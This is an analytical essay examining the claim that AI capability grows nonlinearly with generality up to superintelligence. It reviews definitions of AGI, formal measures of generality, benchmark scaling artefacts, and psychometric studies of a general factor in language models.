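# Whether AI capability grows nonlinearly with generality, and what that implies for superhuman AI

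## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long classified systems by how many different tasks they can do. Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, could not label photographs unless engineers rebuilt or retrained it. General-purpose AI handles many tasks, including some that its developers never trained it to do. Familiar examples are ChatGPT and the other chatbots that run on large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that roughly matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means a system that exceeds humans on virtually all tasks.

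Some people claim that each increase in the range of tasks an AI system can do brings a more than proportional gain in capability, and that these gains continue until the system exceeds humans on every dimension.

Generality, in this claim, is the range of tasks and environments a system can handle. Capability is how well a system performs on a stated set of tasks, measured on a stated scale. A system can have one without much of the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superb at chess but could do nothing else. The chatbots of 2025 could do a little mathematics and write some poetry and code, though not always well, as *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) observes on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

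Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 academic subjects. Another, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions. Human experts average about 70% on it, according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay against building superintelligence, *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Benchmark scores are usually given as percentages, a choice of scale that caps them at 100%.

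There is no agreed threshold for AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed six levels, from “No AI” to “Superhuman”. Aguirre reserves “full” AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, a standard no individual human meets. He also doubts that there is a human level at all, because people vary so much in each kind of cognitive work and a machine's strengths need not follow the human pattern.

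*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats "AGI" as too vague to be very useful and keeps "superintelligence", which it uses for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. But definitions of superintelligence also vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, required a system to vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare the system with large organisations of humans.

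### Three premises

No canonical statement of the claim appears to exist. The version here is a reconstruction from writers who each hold some part of it, and it has three premises, any of which could fail while the others stand:

1. Generality comes in degrees, and developers can raise it step by step.
2. Capability is a convex function of generality: each equal step of generality adds more capability than the step before it.
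3. The process continues until the system exceeds humans on every ability.

If C(g) is capability at generality g, convexity means that C(g + 2h) − C(g + h) is larger than C(g + h) − C(g) for any step h.

The claim that generality comes in degrees is the easiest of these to find in print. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) argues that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably impossible with realistic resources, so real systems show varying degrees of limited generality, and humans are unlikely to be at the maximum. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the same companion website, notes that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best chess programs, yet their ability to learn and solve new problems is immensely more general than Deep Blue's. Aguirre likewise describes his categories, from narrow AI to superintelligence, as points along continuous spectra. These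 points do not tie a given breadth to a given level of skill, so a mind could be broad and still weaker than a human at nearly everything.

None of these authors claims convexity outright, though Aguirre comes close. He defines AGI through three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the combination makes humans so effective and so different from current software. On this view, each property is worth more when the others are present. If usefulness were the product of the three (Aguirre offers no formula), doubling all of them would multiply it by eight, while doubling generality alone would only double it. His argument therefore supports a steepening curve only where autonomy and intelligence rise along with generality.

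A second argument for convexity is that different tasks use some of the same mental operations. Summarising a lease, for example, takes nearly the same operations as summarising an employment contract, though the documents look different. If most tasks overlap in this way, improving a shared operation helps with every task that uses it, so a broader system improves on more tasks.

Suppose a system handles n tasks at an average level q, and define its total capability as n × q. If q stays the same as tasks are added, total capability grows linearly. It grows faster than linearly if q rises steadily with n, that is, if learning new tasks makes the system better at the old ones. It grows slower than linearly if the tasks interfere with one another. Breadth alone therefore doesn't produce faster-than-linear growth, which depends on whether tasks help one another and how much.

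Bostrom is the nearest source for the idea that the process continues past human level. He expected the step from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence to be much quicker than reaching human level, and he described a scenario in which a machine designs a smarter version of itself, which then designs a smarter one, with each cycle faster than the last. He also said a machine would have advantages over a brain, since an artificial neuron can run a million times faster and each copy of a program can start with everything its predecessors learned. Leibo and colleagues describe four pathways beyond AGI: scaling up existing systems, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They also discuss frictions and bottlenecks, and conclude only that continued acceleration over the next years “cannot be ruled out”.

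These arguments mostly concern speed. They describe how capability grows over time, whereas the reconstructed claim describes how it grows with generality. Progress could accelerate simply because more money and machines go into it, even if each step in generality added the same amount of capability as before. Fast neurons and easy copying would also benefit a narrow program as much as a general one.

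### Why “nonlinear” needs two scales

The shape of a curve depends on the units on its axes, and the convexity premise is unusually sensitive to them. As an example, five imaginary models, A to E, attempt the same kind of task, which takes a skilled human a minute. Each model is more general than the one before by the same amount. Model A succeeds half the time, and the odds of success (successes per failure) quadruple from each model to the next.

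| Model | Odds of success | Percentage correct | Log-odds | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 minute |
| B | 4 | 80% | 1.39 | 3.1 minutes |
| C | 16 | 94.1% | 2.77 | 11.4 minutes |
| D | 64 | 98.5% | 4.16 | 45 minutes |
| E | 256 | 99.6% | 5.55 | 178 minutes |

Progress slows when measured as a percentage, with gains of 30 points, then 14, then about 4, then about 1. But the log-odds rise by 1.39 each time. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and statisticians often use them because they have no ceiling.

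In the last column, a longer task is a chain of one-minute steps, and an error in any step fails the whole task. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the length it completes half the time is n = ln(½) / ln(p) steps. Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step task, which requires about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. On this scale the models go from one minute to almost three hours, and each gain is larger than the one before.

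So progress across the same five models slows, stays steady or accelerates, depending on the column. Readers will think the field is nearing its limit if they look at the percentages, but that it has barely started if they look at task lengths.

The horizontal axis matters just as much. If each model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, even the last column flattens out when task length is plotted against computing power on a linear scale, because each tenfold increase in computing power yields less than a fourfold increase in task length. Generality is harder to plot than computing power because it has no natural unit, and researchers have proposed competing formal measures of it.

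Rescaling the axes can make any steadily rising curve straight, convex or concave. The convexity premise is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses both scales for reasons other than the shape they produce. Task length is a reasonable choice of output scale because it is close to what an employer would pay for. But using it assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail, which is false for work where people can notice a mistake and go back.

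Whether a system exceeds humans does not depend on the units in this way. If a model scores above a human on some ability, it still does so after any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. The premise about exceeding humans is therefore better defined than the claim of convexity, whether or not it is true, but convexity does not establish it. If generality is the share of human tasks that a system can handle, it stops at 100%. Capability could rise ever more steeply up to that point and still end below the best human on many tasks, or it could level off and still end above.

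### Curves, jumps and many dimensions

People who call AI progress nonlinear may mean any of three things, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

In the claim itself, "nonlinearly" means along a convex curve. Compound interest is a familiar example, since the balance grows by more each year without any sudden change.

A discontinuity is a sudden jump. A light switch has one, but its response isn't convex, because pressing harder after the light comes on has no further effect. In discussions of AI, people usually have in mind the jump from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are broadly similar apart from a three- to fourfold difference in size. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* leaves open whether current systems need only a little more scale to cross the same gap, or whether they need one new algorithmic idea or four. Other writers posit a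 universality threshold, a level of generality beyond which a system can learn anything a human can. If generality arrives in such a jump, the case for rapid progress may well be stronger, but the premise that developers can raise generality step by step becomes doubtful.

The third meaning is that intelligence is not one quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the opposite view the “linear model”, which assumes that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. “Linear” here refers to a ranking along a line, not to the slope of a graph. Their nonlinear view makes the claim of convex gains hard to defend, because it leaves no single quantity to plot on the vertical axis. A defender can add up scores on a fixed list of tasks, but the total then depends on which tasks are included and how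 each is weighted.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

A series of systems, including intermediate cases, in which each handles a wider range of unfamiliar tasks than the last would be evidence that generality comes in degrees. The tasks must be unfamiliar because fifty narrow programs bundled together can cover fifty tasks but fail on a fifty-first, and bundling them shouldn't count as an advance in generality. A wide gap with no intermediate systems would count against the premise, as would a ranking of systems by breadth that reversed whenever testers used a different but equally reasonable set of tasks.

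Testing convexity requires measuring generality separately from capability. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* defines a general agent as one with similar success, usually good or usually bad, across a wide range of tasks. By that definition, a system that fails at everything is perfectly general, and whether systems can become more capable without becoming more general is an open question. If "more general" means "does well at more things", some of the link between generality and capability is true by definition, so a graph of one against the other gives little evidence about how they are related.

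The cleanest test would compare systems that differ in breadth but have the same computing power and data quality, on scales the testers chose beforehand. Capability gains that grew with each equal step in breadth would support the premise, and constant or shrinking gains would count against it. Successive commercial models make a poor test because developers change size, data, training method and breadth at once.

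The premise that the system ends up ahead of humans on every ability is the easiest to refute, since one permanent exception would be enough. The wording in *Superintelligence Strategy*, "virtually all tasks", allows a few exceptions. An ability that lags behind the others is weak evidence either way, because the weakness may disappear with the next model. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". An ability that stayed flat while generality rose would be much stronger evidence against the premise, if there were also an explanation of why more breadth would never improve it. The strongest evidence for the premise would be that abilities no developer had targeted passed the human level along with the rest. Testers would first have to specify which human level they meant, because a typical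 adult, the best living expert and a large organisation differ greatly in what they can do.

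## How generality is defined and measured

A test of the convexity premise requires a measure of generality that is independent of capability, but few published measures are. Several make part of the claim true or false before anyone has tested a system.

### An average over every computable task

The best-known formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses this as a formula.

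In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. Almost any game, test or job fits this frame. In their example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. With heavily biased coins, that strategy can do badly, and a player who counts the heads and adjusts will do better. Unlike the fixed strategy, which suits one environment, this adaptive strategy suits a whole family of them.

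The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, including ones with an element of chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
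- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

An agent that learns to handle one more environment, and gets no worse elsewhere, must get a higher score on Legg and Hutter's measure. "More general systems are more capable" is therefore partly true by definition. The definition fixes the direction of the curve of capability against generality, but not its full shape. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1 (provided that no program is the beginning of another), so the score has a ceiling. If an agent masters environments in order of complexity, one bit at a time, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero, so the curve can't stay convex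 on this scale. Someone who believes in convex gains could reply that one complex task, such as designing a drug, may be worth more than a million simple ones. That seems fair to me as a matter of human values, but it replaces Legg and Hutter's weights with different ones.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score to argue that intelligence forms a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence as regions along it. At the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score but that no computer can run. They don't mean the score to be applied literally, and it can't be, because a computer can approach its exact value but never reach it. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward. The score therefore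 supports the idea that generality comes in degrees, but only in principle.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. An environment's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. If the description takes 10 bits in one language and 30 in another, the environment's weight is about a million times smaller in the second.

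### Learning with little practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argues against scoring systems by their skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he says, a developer can achieve high skill at almost any task, and the resulting system may be no better at anything new. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the tasks required it to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks that nobody announced in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

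In Chollet's terms, a training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is only a "skill program". A bundle of such networks is therefore not a general system.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces the definition of intelligence to the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. It argues that a more intelligent system is then also more generally intelligent, because a more efficient learner can learn a broader range of skills. The link between generality and intelligence is again true by definition, here because intelligence is defined as efficiency in learning.

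Whether the gains are convex depends on how efficiency is measured. Suppose four systems each have 1,000 hours to practise, and need 100, 75, 50 and 25 hours per skill. They learn 10, 13, 20 and 40 skills. Each 25-hour saving per skill adds more skills than the one before, so the curve is convex. But if efficiency means skills learned per 1,000 hours, the four systems lie on a straight line, because both axes show the same number. The gains would be convex in these units only if something else were also true, such as each skill making the next one quicker to learn.

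*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, expresses doubt that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it acknowledges that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

Chollet also denies that humans are general in any absolute sense. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a rule that goes to the farthest point each time. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three much less well, and in four hardly at all. Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit, and thinks machines with a broader scope are possible. But he considers it entirely subjective whether one scope is more valuable than another, so on his view "exceeds humans on every ability" has a clear meaning only once someone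 has listed the abilities.

### Breadth without skill

José Hernández-Orallo and co-workers devised a measure that separates capability from generality. A tester ranks tasks by difficulty and plots the share that a system solves at each level. Capability is the area under this "agent characteristic curve". Generality is higher the closer the system comes to solving every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) later adapted the measure in *On the Measure of a Model*.

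If Ψ is capability and H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, the spread of its successes is

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

and its generality is 1/S. For a perfect cliff, H is exactly half of Ψ, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The table applies the formula to four imaginary systems, on tasks spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10.

| System | What it solves | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
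|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 50% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | Everything above 5, nothing easier | 50% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| D | Everything up to 1, nothing harder | 10% | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

A, B and C have the same average score, but users would immediately notice the difference between them. If A solves a task, it also solves every easier one, so users know what they can rely on it to do. B may fail a trivial task and then solve a very hard one.

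D is a poor system by any standard, but it is as general as A. On this measure, more generality doesn't by itself mean more capability, so whether the two rise together has to be tested experimentally.

The correlation between capability and generality varies widely in the inventors' own data. Among 496 people who attempted 23 maze puzzles, it was 0.03, or practically none (1 would be perfect correlation). Among 48 people who completed series of letters, it was 0.36. On an object-recognition test that compared humans, macaques and neural networks, it reached 0.92, but that test covered a narrow range of difficulty, and its design alone might explain the result. These correlations compare different people, animals and programs. The convexity premise is about how one system's capability changes as its generality increases, and none of these studies raised a system's generality step by step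 to measure that.

Generality should arguably help when resources are limited. Suppose that mastering a task of difficulty h takes h units of computing, and that tasks are spread evenly, one per unit of difficulty. System A then needs 12.5 units, B needs 25 and C needs 37.5. A gets the same average score as B with half the computing because it uses none on hard tasks while easy ones remain unsolved. But extending A's success from difficulty 5 to difficulty 10 would bring the total to 50 units, four times the computing for twice the capability. Under this assumption, a general system needs the least computing to reach a given capability, but further resources still bring diminishing returns.

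A system's measured generality depends on how testers rank tasks by difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is hard for a person but trivial for a pocket calculator. If testers rank tasks by how often people fail, the calculator solves hard tasks and misses easy ones, like system C. If they rank tasks by the number of computing steps, multiplication ranks as easier and the calculator's results look less unusual. The inventors found a similar problem when they tested 419 programs that identify species of iris. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty, but not under another.

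### Levels, degrees and percentages

The graded schemes are easier to apply. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's six levels and rates each system for both performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than every human. Generality has only two categories, narrow and general. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The paper rates the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.

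"Levels of AGI" defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's generality depends on the target. In 2023 ChatGPT reached "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. It therefore met a lower target on a wide range of tasks but the "Competent" target on only a narrow range.

Measuring generality by the number of tasks a model passes can also make steady improvement look nonlinear. Suppose a model's scores on 1,000 tasks form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pass mark is 50, and each new model scores 10 points higher than the last on every task. As the average score rises from 30 to 70, the number of tasks passed goes from 23 to 159, 500, 841 and 977. Someone who saw only the first three models would conclude that generality was accelerating, even though scores on every task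 had risen at a constant rate.

Morris and colleagues come close to claiming that capability grows nonlinearly with generality. They write that the rate of progression between levels "may be nonlinear", and that the ability to learn new skills may speed it up, but they give no data. Their levels couldn't confirm this because they are ranks, with no common unit for comparing the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile with the step from the 99th percentile to outperforming everyone. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably below 100%.

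Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, find a division into narrow and general too coarse. Forecasting an AI agent's impact, they argue, takes a finer idea of how general it is. Above a zero level they distinguish five degrees:

1. mastery of a single task, such as one game
2. mastery of a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
3. success in several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language and logic
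4. success in the majority of human cognitive domains
5. the entire range of human cognitive tasks

They place AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at the first degree and ChatGPT-3.5 at the third. The scheme provides the intermediate cases that the first premise of the claim needs. It helps less with convexity because its degrees are ranks too, and because each requires mastery or success, which leaves no obvious place for a system like D that does a little of everything badly. The scale also ends at human breadth, so it can't represent a broader system.

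*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, scores AI systems on a percentage scale where 100% represents a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each ability is measured with adapted human psychological tests and counts for 10% of the total, a weighting chosen "to prioritize breadth". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with the most serious deficits in basic abilities such as storing long-term memories. In August 2026, the paper's website still showed no later model.

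The rise of 30 points is large, but two scores aren't enough to show whether growth is nonlinear, because any two points lie on a straight line. The scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure how far a system has gone beyond that. The total score also depends on weighting every ability equally. A system that was perfect at nine abilities and had no long-term memory would score 90%, but it would score 50% if memory counted for half the total.

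### The choice of tasks

Raji, Bender and colleagues' main complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) is that there is no neutral list of tasks. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything, with a "Carrot Room", a "Tall Hall" and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare the museum to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests, both of which researchers have treated as measures of general ability. They argue that the tasks in such benchmarks are mostly whatever the developers had available. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

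Raji and colleagues would expect the tasks in a real test of general ability to be chosen systematically or based on a theory of the abilities involved. Hendrycks and colleagues base theirs on such a theory, which answers part of the objection. But the theory describes humans, and a machine's abilities may not divide up in the same way. Chollet accepts this limitation because he considers a human frame of reference necessary. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing tasks by including all computable ones, but they still have to choose how to weight them.

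The objection matters less when one system is better than another at every task, because the better system has the higher average whatever the weights. But even when each new system improves on the last at every task, the choice of weights can determine whether progress looks convex. Suppose three successive systems score 10, 20 and 40 on language tasks and 10, 40 and 50 on spatial ones. With equal weights, their averages are 10, 30 and 45, so the second gain is smaller than the first. If language counts for 90%, the averages are 10, 22 and 41, and the second gain is larger.

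Dhar and colleagues respond by proposing to treat generality as multitask performance, the average score a model can expect on tasks drawn at random from the environment where people will use it. This replaces both the fixed list of tasks and the search for an underlying trait called intelligence. They compared language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that the better model on one was not necessarily better on the other. Testers can add new tasks as uses change. But someone still has to specify how likely each task is, and those probabilities serve as weights in the average.

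They support this with a theorem that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in a tester's estimate by a factor of about √n, so sixteen tasks would give an estimate about four times as precise as one task. This is a good reason to test widely, but it concerns the precision of the measurement and gives no reason to think that broader systems are more capable.

Their proposal creates a problem for the convexity premise. If generality and capability are both a model's average score, a graph of one against the other is a straight line by definition, so it cannot curve upward.

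Elsewhere, the same paper follows Hernández-Orallo in defining generality as the reciprocal of spread, but it uses a different formula for spread. Its squared spread is the sum of the squared distances between each success's difficulty and the average difficulty of all successes. Even a perfect cliff, where a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it, therefore has some spread, and a cliff at a higher difficulty has more. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 has a squared spread of 42.7. One that solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 has a squared spread of 41.7, so it counts as slightly more general, although it is less capable and less predictable. Among systems with perfect cliffs, this formula makes capability fall as generality rises.

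## Whether abilities rise together

The simplest way generality could be useful is if abilities rise together, so that work on one improves many. Psychologists have studied a version of this question in people for over a century, and AI researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models.

### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average somewhat better at rotating shapes in their minds. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they move perfectly in step. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The table gives invented figures for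 four tests, with an average correlation of 0.45.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Memory for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory for digits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, the general factor or *g*, explains such a pattern. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the factor. If the tests have only the factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 produce every number in the table (for example, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. These shares average 48% here, and usually 40 to 50% in real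 human data.

If the factor is a real resource that someone could increase, raising it by one standard deviation would raise the four scores by 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, or 2.7 in total, whereas practising digits alone might improve only one score. General improvement would then have a large advantage, but its gains would be linear, because the next standard deviation would add another 2.7. For the gains to grow, the factor would have to affect each score more strongly in people who already had more of it.

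### Diminishing returns

Spearman's own data, however, suggested that the general factor accounts for less of the variation among more able people, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. He thought that extra mental "energy" helped people less when they already had plenty. Detterman and Daniel later suggested that a weak central process lowers all of a person's abilities to a similar level, while the abilities of people without such a weakness can vary.

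The law is controversial, and *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* reviews the main objections. One is that if both groups take the same tests, the more able group may find many questions too easy to need much thought. When Fogarty and Stankov gave the more able group harder problems in 1995, the pattern disappeared, and that group even had the higher correlations.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen also objected that the more able groups generally varied less in ability, which by itself lowers correlations. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the test, and the two parts vary equally. The correlation between two such tests is 0.5. In a group whose general part has half the spread, and so a quarter of the variance, the correlation is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. An extra unit of general ability still adds as much to every score, so the law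 may not be evidence about returns to general ability.

### Are better programs more general?

In the same paper, José Hernández-Orallo looked for Spearman's pattern in AI systems by comparing correlations between tasks across whole groups of systems. The variance of a single system's results would be misleading because it depends on the pass rate. If a system passes a proportion p of its tasks and fails the rest, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a system that passes half its tasks and 0.09 for one that passes 90%. The better system looks more even across tasks simply because it passes more of them.

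His first group consisted of 23 programs from a 2015 competition in general video-game playing. They attempted 245 tasks, five levels in each of 49 games they had not seen before. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and a single factor accounted for 22% of the variance. Different programs tended to do well on different games. When he sorted the programs by ability, the correlations showed no clear trend. They rose slightly when he matched harder tasks to better programs, but the trend was statistically significant for only some groupings. He concluded that the best entrants were not really general game players.

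In the second experiment, 400 randomly generated programs each acted in 256 artificial worlds. Each world was a row of 0s and 1s that changed according to a fixed rule, and programs earned rewards for being near 1s. The average correlation was 0.125. But a program that just wrote 1s could do well in many worlds without responding to any of them. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the goal in half of the worlds and let a new set of programs observe their rewards. The average correlation fell to 0.004. Much of the apparent generality probably came from the shared scoring rule.

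After matching difficulty to ability again, Hernández-Orallo found very small upward slopes. He suggested a hypothesis opposite to Spearman's, a "universal law of augmenting returns", under which correlations between tasks grow stronger as AI systems become more able, provided the tasks suit their level. He says his data do not clearly support it. The hypothesis is probably the closest this literature comes to the convexity premise, though it concerns the strength of correlations, not the size of gains.

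Even a strong general factor would not show that any particular system is general. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of two systems that both average 0.8 across five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The general factor describes how scores vary across a population, so it does not show which systems fail completely at some task.

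### The general factor in language models

Scores on different tasks correlate much more strongly among language models than among those game-playing programs. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), and concluded that the models' capabilities are not a single ability.

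Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, mostly small by today's standards, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. They found a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, rather than the four narrower factors they had expected.

Most later studies also find that one dimension explains most of the variance in scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported the same percentage for one factor across ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reported that one dimension accounted for 90% across five benchmarks covering general knowledge,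 school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, plus a narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
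| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that such a component also includes noise specific to each benchmark, whereas a common factor covers only what the benchmarks share. The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests, and for k tests with an average correlation of r it is roughly (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five tests as closely related as human ones would give 56 to 60%. That range is a fairer comparison for the models' 90% than the usual human figure of 40 to 50%, though 90% is still much higher.

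The number of factors depends partly on the method. *One Capability or Many?* extracted three factors from its own data, the largest accounting for 74.5% of the shared variance. Four factors scored better on a standard statistical criterion, which favors any factor that improves the fit, however slightly. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were also correlated (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning), so a higher-level general factor could underlie them, as it does in many models of human intelligence. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but that factor did not fully explain the links between tests with similar content. According to that paper, Ruan and colleagues (2024) described model performance with several components.

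Some of the difference from humans comes from the tests. Many of the tests Ilić and Gignac used had hundreds of questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so the scores contained little random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. The tests were also rather similar. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, and no test measured spatial ability. But human verbal tests are also similar and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

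There is some evidence that the factor is weakening as models improve. Krakauer grouped models by release date and found that, on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the last four. He attributes the decline to the arrival of models specialised in step-by-step reasoning. The pattern looks like Spearman's law, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Jensen's objection also applies, since scores near a benchmark's ceiling have little room to vary together. Other studies from 2026 found factors that account for about 75% of the variance, which is further evidence against the idea that the general dimension has disappeared, though those studies pool weak and strong models.

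### What a correlation leaves open

None of these studies tested whether improving one ability changes the others. Abilities can correlate without helping each other. Suppose four developers have training budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units. Each spends half on mathematics and half on history, training in one subject doesn't help the other, and each unit spent on a subject raises its score by ten points. The developers then score 10, 20, 30 and 40 in both subjects, so the correlation is perfect and a single factor accounts for all the variation. If the developer with the largest budget spends another unit on mathematics, its mathematics score rises to 50 and its history score stays at 40.

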